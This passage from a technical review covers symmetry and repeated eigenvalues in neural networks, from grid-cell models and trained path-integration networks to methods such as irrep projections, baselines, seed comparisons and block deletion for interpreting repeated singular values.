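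Even a very weak cubic term would break an exact tie. In a square box the tie is only approximate, because no three allowed waves of equal length are exactly 60 degrees apart. But in the box 100 units wide, the waves with cycles (4, 1), (−3, 3) and (−1, −4) are within two degrees of that spacing. Their average eigenvalue is less than 0.2 per cent below the maximum, so a small penalty can still favour hexagons.

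Constraints other than non-negativity can do this too. According to Sorscher and colleagues, most nonlinear functions with a cubic part favour hexagons, whereas functions that treat $g$ and $-g$ alike can produce squares. Two networks can therefore receive the same place-cell signals, with the same eigenvalues, and develop different patterns because their neurons use different activation functions. A researcher couldn't predict from the eigenvalues alone which network would have grid cells.

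The penalty also doesn't determine where the peaks lie or how the grid is rotated. Dordek and colleagues calculated that in very large boxes, all angles between 0 and 15 degrees to the nearest wall should be equally common, but the angles measured in real grid cells cluster around 7.5 degrees.

### Place cells, copies and modules

Hexagons from PCA depend on place cells having a negative surround, which removes the average from the input. Dordek and colleagues found no hexagons with plain Gaussian inputs, even with non-negative weights, unless they removed the average in another way, such as by using changes in activity over time. But Dorrell and Whittington write in their review of two decades of theory, *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (2026), that plain Gaussians describe real place cells better. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid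 Cells* (2023) compared two of the theory's mathematical assumptions with recordings of place cells and found that neither is likely to hold.

Another difficulty is that non-negative PCA produces grids with two orientations, 30 degrees apart. Real grid cells come in modules, and the cells in a module share the same grid, shifted to different positions but not rotated. A simple explanation for the two orientations is that the box is square. Rotating the box by 90 degrees leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so a grid and its rotated copy are equally good. Since a hexagonal grid looks the same after every 60-degree rotation, rotating it by 90 degrees is equivalent to rotating it by 30.

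Modules also differ in spacing. When Dordek and colleagues trained 50 outputs in sequence, each on what the earlier ones had left unexplained, the clearest grids fell into two groups whose spacings differed by a factor of about 1.4. Experiments had found a similar average ratio between neighbouring modules, 1.42, but had found at least five modules. Sorscher and colleagues traced such ratios in their own simulations to the simulated environment, a square box with joined edges. The longest waves that fit into this box have frequencies in the proportions 1, $\sqrt2$, 2, $\sqrt5$ and $2\sqrt2$, so ratios of about 1.4 appear whatever the place cells do. They doubted that this could explain the ratio in the brain, where nothing corresponds to such a box.

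### The dispute over trained networks

In 2018, two teams reported that recurrent networks trained on path integration develop grid-like cells, which suggested that the task itself might explain them. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected in 2022 that such networks produce grid cells only with particular design choices. Sorscher and colleagues replied, and Schaeffer and others answered with two more papers.

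The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) reports that hexagons require both non-negative activity and place cells with a negative surround. It also reports that the supposed grid cells of one of the 2018 networks scored no higher than smoothed random noise. Path integration alone is therefore not enough, and whether the extra conditions are realistic remains an open question. Tang, Barron and Bogacz (2024), in *Learning Grid Cells by Predictive Coding*, credit the 2023 study with clarifying the controversy. Their network, which learns by a different rule, also lost its hexagons when they allowed negative activity or stopped encouraging most cells to be silent.

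Dorrell and Whittington don't think the need for particular settings is fatal, since the brain could have those settings. They consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem. *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) also describes the link between grid cells and path integration in the early networks as weak.

Sorscher and colleagues also compared their trained network with recordings of 778 entorhinal neurons from rats. The network's cells predicted the rats' firing maps nearly as well as neurons from other rats did, but so did random maps with the same averages and covariances as the recordings. This test therefore can't show that the network forms its maps the way the brain does. It also illustrates that covariances reveal little about the pattern of any one cell.

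The same study found mixed eigenvectors inside the trained network. In older models, where researchers set the connections by hand, the six leading eigenvectors of the connection matrix were clean waves once the neurons were arranged in order on a sheet. The trained network's individual eigenvectors weren't clear waves, but combinations of the ten leading ones were, so the network had a similar mechanism that no single eigenvector revealed. This match is unlikely to be chance, because combinations of ten random directions in the space of the network's 4,096 neurons could reproduce almost none of any given wave.

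### Adding movement to the code

Path integration does seem to supply what PCA lacks. When Sorscher and colleagues trained recurrent networks on it, the grids lined up in a single module. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, worked out the reason by requiring that every movement $\Delta\mathbf x$ have a matrix $T$ that updates the neural code correctly from any position:

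$$\mathbf g(\mathbf x+\Delta\mathbf x)=T(\Delta\mathbf x)\,\mathbf g(\mathbf x).$$

These matrices form a representation of the group of shifts, so the code must consist of waves, with each frequency using two dimensions. This limits $N$ neurons to fewer than $N/2$ frequencies. A cell needs several frequencies to keep its activity non-negative. Shifted copies of one cell can share the same frequencies, but grids turned at different angles would need more.

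Dorrell and colleagues also found a tie when they rewarded the code only for the average squared distance between its vectors for different positions. Every regular lattice did equally well, whatever its shape or spacing. Hexagonal lattices did best once the objective gave more weight to places the animal visits and less to telling apart places very close together. These two weightings favour a band of frequencies, and a hexagonal lattice fits the most frequencies into it. Several modules appeared when the objective also stopped rewarding extra distance between positions that were already easy to distinguish.

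Dorrell and Whittington conclude that researchers largely agree on an explanation of grid cells that combines accurate encoding of position, path integration and biological limits such as non-negative firing. No model derived from these principles yet reproduces everything observed in real grid cells. Some real grid cells also respond to the direction the animal is heading, and they appear to shift the brain's estimate of position. Standard recurrent networks trained on path integration seem to shift their estimate using cells that fire in stripes, and they can keep track of position without their grid cells.

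## How to tell forced repetition from a distributed code

Several nearly equal singular values in a network may come from a symmetry, but they can also come from random starting weights, features packed into too few dimensions, or a code that really is distributed. The singular values alone aren't enough to tell these causes apart, but a few further measurements can be, at least when the researcher has a symmetry group in mind.

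A hypothetical network has learned to multiply the 120 permutations in $S_5$. Subtracting the column means from its embedding removes the trivial irrep. The five largest singular values are then 5.2, 5.1, 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9, and the rest are below 0.4.

### Counting the repeats

The nontrivial irreps of $S_5$ have dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Five nearly equal singular values could come from one copy of either five-dimensional irrep, or from one copy of a four-dimensional irrep plus the sign irrep, if training happened to make the two equally strong. In the second case, symmetry would explain why four of the values are equal, but not why the fifth matches them.

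Counting leaves four candidates and makes a full copy of the six-dimensional irrep unlikely. It can't establish much more, because noise or a shortage of neurons can make singular values differ when symmetry would make them equal, and unrelated values can happen to be equal.

### Projecting on each irrep

The next step is to measure how much of the five-dimensional subspace belongs to each irrep. For an irrep of dimension $d$, the projection onto its isotypic subspace is

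$$P=\frac{d}{|G|}\sum_{g}\chi(g)^*R(g).$$

Here $|G|$ is the number of group elements, $\chi(g)$ is the irrep's character (the trace of its matrix for $g$), and the star denotes complex conjugation. The matrix $R(g)$ moves the row for each permutation $h$ to the row for $gh$.

This works because of Schur's lemma. A character has the same value on all conjugate operations, so $P$ commutes with the group. By the lemma, $P$ then acts on each irrep as multiplication by a number, which we can find by taking the trace. Characters of different irreps are orthogonal, so this number is 1 on the chosen irrep and 0 on all others.

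Physicists use the same formula to sort quantum states by symmetry. *Isotensor πππ scattering with a ρ resonant subsystem from QCD* (2025) applies it to a group of 48 elements and notes that the number of nonzero eigenvalues of $P$ equals the irrep's dimension times its number of copies, which is a useful check on the code. For full permutation groups, the complex conjugation marked by the star makes no difference, because every permutation is conjugate to its inverse and the characters are therefore real (*On quantum functionals for higher-order tensors*, 2026). For a clock with $n$ hours, adding the projections for frequencies $k$ and $n-k$ gives $\frac2n\sum_g\cos(2\pi kg/n)R(g)$, which keeps the whole plane containing the circle.

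If $u_1,\dots,u_5$ are the singular vectors over the 120 permutations, the irrep's share of their subspace is $\frac15\sum_i\|Pu_i\|^2$. This extends the isotypic energy of Storan and colleagues from a plane to five dimensions. 575-lab's purity and Xu's Fourier concentration are related measures for single frequencies. In the invented network, the shares are:

| Irrep | Directions in its block | Share of the subspace | Average share after random relabelling |
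|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 19% | 1% |
| Standard | 16 | 79% | 13% |
| Standard times sign | 16 | 1% | 13% |
| Both five-dimensional irreps | 50 | 1% | 42% |
| Six-dimensional irrep | 36 | 0% | 30% |

A subspace consisting of exactly one copy each of the standard irrep and the sign would have shares of 80 and 20 per cent, so this shows which candidate is right. Examining the vectors one at a time would have been much less helpful. Suppose the sign's shares of the five vectors are 35, 5, 28, 20 and 7 per cent. Each vector alone looks like a mixture with no clear meaning, but the shares add up to 95 per cent of one direction, so the subspace contains nearly the whole sign pattern.

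The formula also works on a network's outputs or internal signals. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) evaluates a model's function on all transformed versions of an input and uses characters to split it into isotypic parts. The paper defines a residual that is zero only if the function belongs entirely to one irrep.

### Two baselines

The last column of the table shows why a share needs a baseline. Assigning the 120 permutations to the rows at random destroys any connection with the group but leaves the singular values unchanged. Each irrep's average share is then the size of its block divided by 119, the number of directions left after subtracting the means. A share of 30 per cent would therefore be about average for the six-dimensional irrep but far above the sign's average of less than 1 per cent. For the standard irrep, random relabellings would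 typically give a share within about 2 percentage points of 13 per cent, so 79 per cent is far too high to be chance.

Relabelling shows that the order of the labels matters, but not that the group is the reason. If the labels have a natural order, such as years, anything that changes gradually from one label to the next will also beat a random relabelling.

The other baseline is the same network before training. Its largest singular values are also close together, typically a few per cent apart, but they keep falling in small steps. A drop like the one from 4.9 to 0.4 comes from training. The comparison should use the final weights, because subtracting the initial weights from them can put the random initial values back into the matrix.

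### Comparing seeds

When singular values are nearly equal, the individual singular vectors are largely arbitrary, so a comparison with a second network trained from a different random seed should use the subspaces the vectors span. The overlap of two five-dimensional subspaces, $\frac15\sum_{i,j}(u_i^\top u_j')^2$, doesn't depend on the axes chosen inside them. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and averages 0.04 if they are random.

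Even this measure can miss an agreement between two networks. The standard irrep occurs four times in the space of functions on $S_5$, and a circuit of the kind Wu and colleagues found uses one copy, determined by its list of five values. *Hamiltonian parameter inference from resonant inelastic x-ray scattering with active learning* (2025) explains that the split into isotypic blocks is unique, while the split of a block into single copies is fixed only up to a rotation. If the two networks' lists of values are unrelated, their standard parts overlap on average by the equivalent of one direction out of four. Both networks also contain the sign direction, so the average overlap is two directions out of five, or 0.40, even though the networks have the same shares in every block.

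Comparing shares is therefore safer, and *Geometric Complexity Theory and Graph Isomorphism* (2026) gives the reason. Any reversible linear map that commutes with the group sends each isotypic subspace to itself, however it mixes the copies inside. In modular addition, however, even the blocks can differ between seeds, because different runs end up using different frequencies.

### Deleting a whole block

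None of these tests shows that the network uses the structure they detect. To check this, the researcher replaces the embedding $W$ with $(I-P)W$, which deletes one irrep's entire block, and measures accuracy and loss again.

Deleting the standard irrep from the invented network would leave only the sign, which shows whether the answer is even or odd. That narrows the answer to 60 permutations, so accuracy would be about 1.7 per cent. Deleting the sign might have no effect, since the standard irrep already distinguishes all 120 permutations, but that wouldn't prove that the network doesn't use the sign. Rangamani's network, for example, depended on a set of frequencies but still worked when they were deleted one at a time.

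Large losses can mislead too, because deletion gives the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. A fair control is to delete a random part of the embedding with the same number of directions and the same total strength. If that does as much damage, the network is fragile to deletion in general. Deleting individual singular vectors is a poor substitute for deleting blocks, since here each vector contains some of both irreps.

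### Near-equal values early in training

The random starting weights can still affect the spectrum well into training. Xu tracked the two largest singular values of the query matrix $W_Q$ in transformers learning four operations modulo 97, with three seeds each. In all 12 runs, the gap between the two values first shrank to between 0.002 and 0.02, then grew 15- to 25-fold before accuracy on unseen pairs rose. In one addition run, the values were closest at step 1,700, one had become dominant by step 2,800, and the network generalised at step 3,100.

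*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports the opposite order for two other tasks: predicting the nesting depth of brackets, and turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions (SCAN).

| | Brackets | SCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the start | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gap at the end, with weight decay | up to 1.89 | 0.19–0.62 |
| Gap without weight decay | 0.03–0.14 | 0.003–0.033 |
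| Step at which the network generalised | 600–1,400 | 2,500–4,000 |

In both tasks, the gap was still small when the network generalised, and it kept growing for thousands of steps afterwards. The study concludes that weight decay opens the gap after the network has learned the rule, and presents this as a revision of the earlier order.

The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of an open gap. A 15- to 25-fold rise from 0.002 to 0.02 gives a gap of 0.03 to 0.5, and the low end of that range is no larger than the bracket network's gap before training. The smallest gap over many checkpoints will also be smaller than a typical one. Applying one threshold, relative to the largest value, to all three tasks would show how much of the disagreement remains.

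Xu also proposes that nearly equal singular values help to cause grokking, because different orders of training examples would rotate their singular vectors in different directions. This freedom to rotate can't affect training on its own, because the network computes with the matrix, which stays the same when the left and right singular vectors of two equal values rotate together. The networks trained without weight decay kept nearly equal values throughout but didn't generalise.

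Xu calls the opening of the gap "spectral symmetry breaking", but these measurements don't tie the near-equality to a symmetry of the task. The near-equality appears in the bracket task as well as in addition. A researcher who stops an addition run early and finds two nearly equal singular values in $W_Q$ shouldn't assume that the corresponding directions are the cosine and sine of a circle without projecting them first.

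### Features packed into too few dimensions

Training can also produce exactly equal eigenvalues with no group involved. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studies its effect on the spectrum.

They illustrate it with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" point to the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to that plane. If the columns of $W$ are these five unit vectors, the matrix $F=WW^\top$ has eigenvalue 3/2 twice, in the plane, and eigenvalue 2 once, along the axis.

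To measure how much room a feature has, they use its fractional dimensionality,

$$D_i=\frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j(W_i^\top W_j)^2},$$

which is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all others and falls as it overlaps with more of them. It is 2/3 for each corner of the triangle and 1/2 for heads and for tails. The five values add up to 3, the number of dimensions, which is the most they can add up to.

Ivanov and colleagues proved that whenever the total reaches this limit, every feature lies within one eigenspace of $F$. The features in each eigenspace then form a tight frame, meaning that $\sum_iW_iW_i^\top$ is a multiple of the identity on that eigenspace. If the eigenspace has ten dimensions, its eigenvalue occurs ten times.

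Ivanov and colleagues tested the condition in 3,200 small networks that had to compress 1,024 features into 16 to 512 dimensions and reconstruct them. The total came close to the limit in every setting. It fell slightly short when each feature was rarely active, and a few features then spread over several eigenspaces. The condition has been confirmed only in these toy networks, so it may not hold in a language model.

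The triangle has a symmetry that forces its two eigenvalues to be equal, but a tight frame doesn't need one. Take three features with the vectors $(\sqrt3,0)$, $(\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$ and $(-1,2)$. Their lengths are all different and so are the angles between them, yet

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}3+2+1&0+2-2\\0+2-2&0+2+4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their fractional dimensionalities are 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6, which add up to 2, so they meet the condition of the theorem exactly.

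The inner products between features show a difference that the eigenvalues don't. In the triangle, every pair has the inner product −1/2. In the irregular example, the three pairs have 2.45, 1.41 and −1.73, so exchanging two features would change the table of inner products, $W^\top W$. Ivanov and colleagues use this table to classify the regular shapes. However, computing it requires knowing the feature vectors, and finding those is usually the hard part in a real network.

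### Waves with no algorithm behind them

The opposite mistake is to treat waves as evidence of a circuit when PCA would find them anyway. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's result that PCA returns oscillations when signals are smooth or are shifted copies of one another, even if nothing in the data oscillates. They also draw three data sets with identical principal components: a single cloud of points, several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

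An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how shifted copies do this. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bump $z(t)$, scaled by its own factor $a_i$. The data then have one component. If researchers record the neurons in separate sessions, each bump arrives slightly early or late by some $\tau_i$, and

$$a_iz(t+\tau_i)\approx a_iz(t)+a_i\tau_iz'(t).$$

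The slope $z'$ becomes another component, and larger shifts add the curvature $z''$. A bump has one peak, its slope has a peak and a trough, and its curvature has a trough between two peaks, so the three look like waves of rising frequency.

Geneticists have the same problem with maps of principal components. Populations that live near one another tend to be genetically similar. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) explain that this alone creates periodic patterns in the maps, which are easy to confuse with traces of particular migrations. To correct for this, they combined PCA with a model of how genetic similarity falls with distance.

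Equal pairs help to identify some of these phantom waves, but on an open line each wave usually has its own eigenvalue. For a long random walk, PCA with the mean subtracted gives waves, and the $k$th wave's share of the variance is $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, or 61, 15 and 7 per cent for the first three. A comment on *the purposeful drunkard* gives the same 61 per cent for the first component. These shares are also a useful baseline for training paths. In the attention weights that Xu tracked, the first component held 68 to 83 per cent of the variance. Xu found this to be 5 to 20 standard deviations above simulated random walks, so the excess is real, but it is only 7 to 22 percentage points above the 61 per cent baseline.

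If the data have a true shift symmetry, pairs of waves with equal eigenvalues can appear even when no network calculates with them. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) analyses physical systems on a regular grid where every position is equivalent. The components correspond to the waves that fit the grid, and their eigenvalues come from the Fourier transform of the sampled configurations. These systems involve no learning, so the equal pairs are evidence only of symmetry in the data.

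This error is less likely in modular addition than in most tasks, because the network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols. A wave in counting order can't come from smoothness in the inputs, so it must come from the addition table. Years, positions in a room and moments in time already have an order, so artificial data that is equally smooth but otherwise random is a better baseline for them than random relabelling. Deletion remains the most direct test, since removing a phantom wave shouldn't harm the calculation more than the control does.

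Dyer and Kording suggest other methods, such as independent component analysis, which doesn't require perpendicular components. But they warn that more flexible methods can also find structure that isn't there, and cite a technique for finding rotations in neural activity that has detected rotations in data that had none.

### When nobody knows the group

The projection formula requires a group, but Wang and colleagues derive the basis from the training data instead of choosing a group. For each first input $x$, they form a matrix whose entry in row $y$ and column $z$ is the probability that the second input is $y$ and the answer is $z$. For addition modulo $p$, this matrix is a shift by $x$ places, divided by $p$. The common eigenvectors of these shifts are the Fourier waves.

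Several matrices together can fix axes that a single matrix leaves free. For example, the five-hour matrix with 0.3 everywhere off the diagonal allows any axes within a four-dimensional eigenspace. A shift by one hour has a different complex eigenvalue for each wave, so only the waves are eigenvectors of both matrices.

Wang and colleagues tested this on XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ. In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011, so their XOR is 110, or 6. For the numbers 0 to 63, the matrices share the Hadamard basis, whose patterns contain only 1 and −1. With two bits, the patterns are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). As predicted, training produced neurons with weights concentrated on one such pattern. Each pattern is a one-dimensional real irrep, so XOR's own table symmetry doesn't force any singular values to repeat, and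 equal values in such a network would need another explanation.

The method relies on an approximation for small weights. To test the approximation, Wang and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons on addition modulo 7 and compared the network with their simplified equations. About half the neurons each settled on a single frequency, and 93 per cent of those matched the prediction. There are only three frequencies modulo 7, so guessing would have matched about a third.

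The method also needs matrices that commute. For $S_5$ they don't, so no common set of eigenvectors exists and the best result is a set of blocks. The equations of He and colleagues show the same limit in training. The energy that training increases is a sum with one term for each irrep,

$$\sum_\rho d_\rho\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\hat\xi[\rho]^*\,\hat\theta^2[\rho]\,\hat\theta^1[\rho]\bigr),$$

where $\hat\theta^1$, $\hat\theta^2$ and $\hat\xi$ are a neuron's coefficient matrices for the two inputs and the output (the 2 is a label, not a square). No term combines two irreps. Inside each term, however, the matrices multiply, so their entries affect one another and don't grow separately as the Fourier waves do.

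Without a prediction from the data, a researcher may try one basis after another. Trying a fixed list of bases does limited harm. For random noise over 97 numbers, the strongest of the 48 frequencies has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding a share of 0.14. With a choice of 20 unrelated bases, that threshold rises to 0.19, and with 1,000 it rises to 0.25. The 32 possible generators for multiplication modulo 97 don't count as separate attempts, because changing the generator only renames the frequencies.

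Choosing the order of the labels freely is far more likely to mislead. If a list of numbers is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the labels can be arranged so that the values rise steadily and then fall. This produces a triangle wave, with 98.6 per cent of its variance at a single frequency, even if the numbers were pure noise. An order found this way has to pass a test on something that wasn't used to choose it, such as another layer or a network trained from a different seed.

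If every basis tried fails, the code may be distributed, or the right basis may not have been tried. Showing that the network needs nearly all its directions doesn't show which is true. An addition network for $p=113$ that used every frequency equally would need 112 directions and have a perfectly flat spectrum, but its code would still consist of 56 circles.
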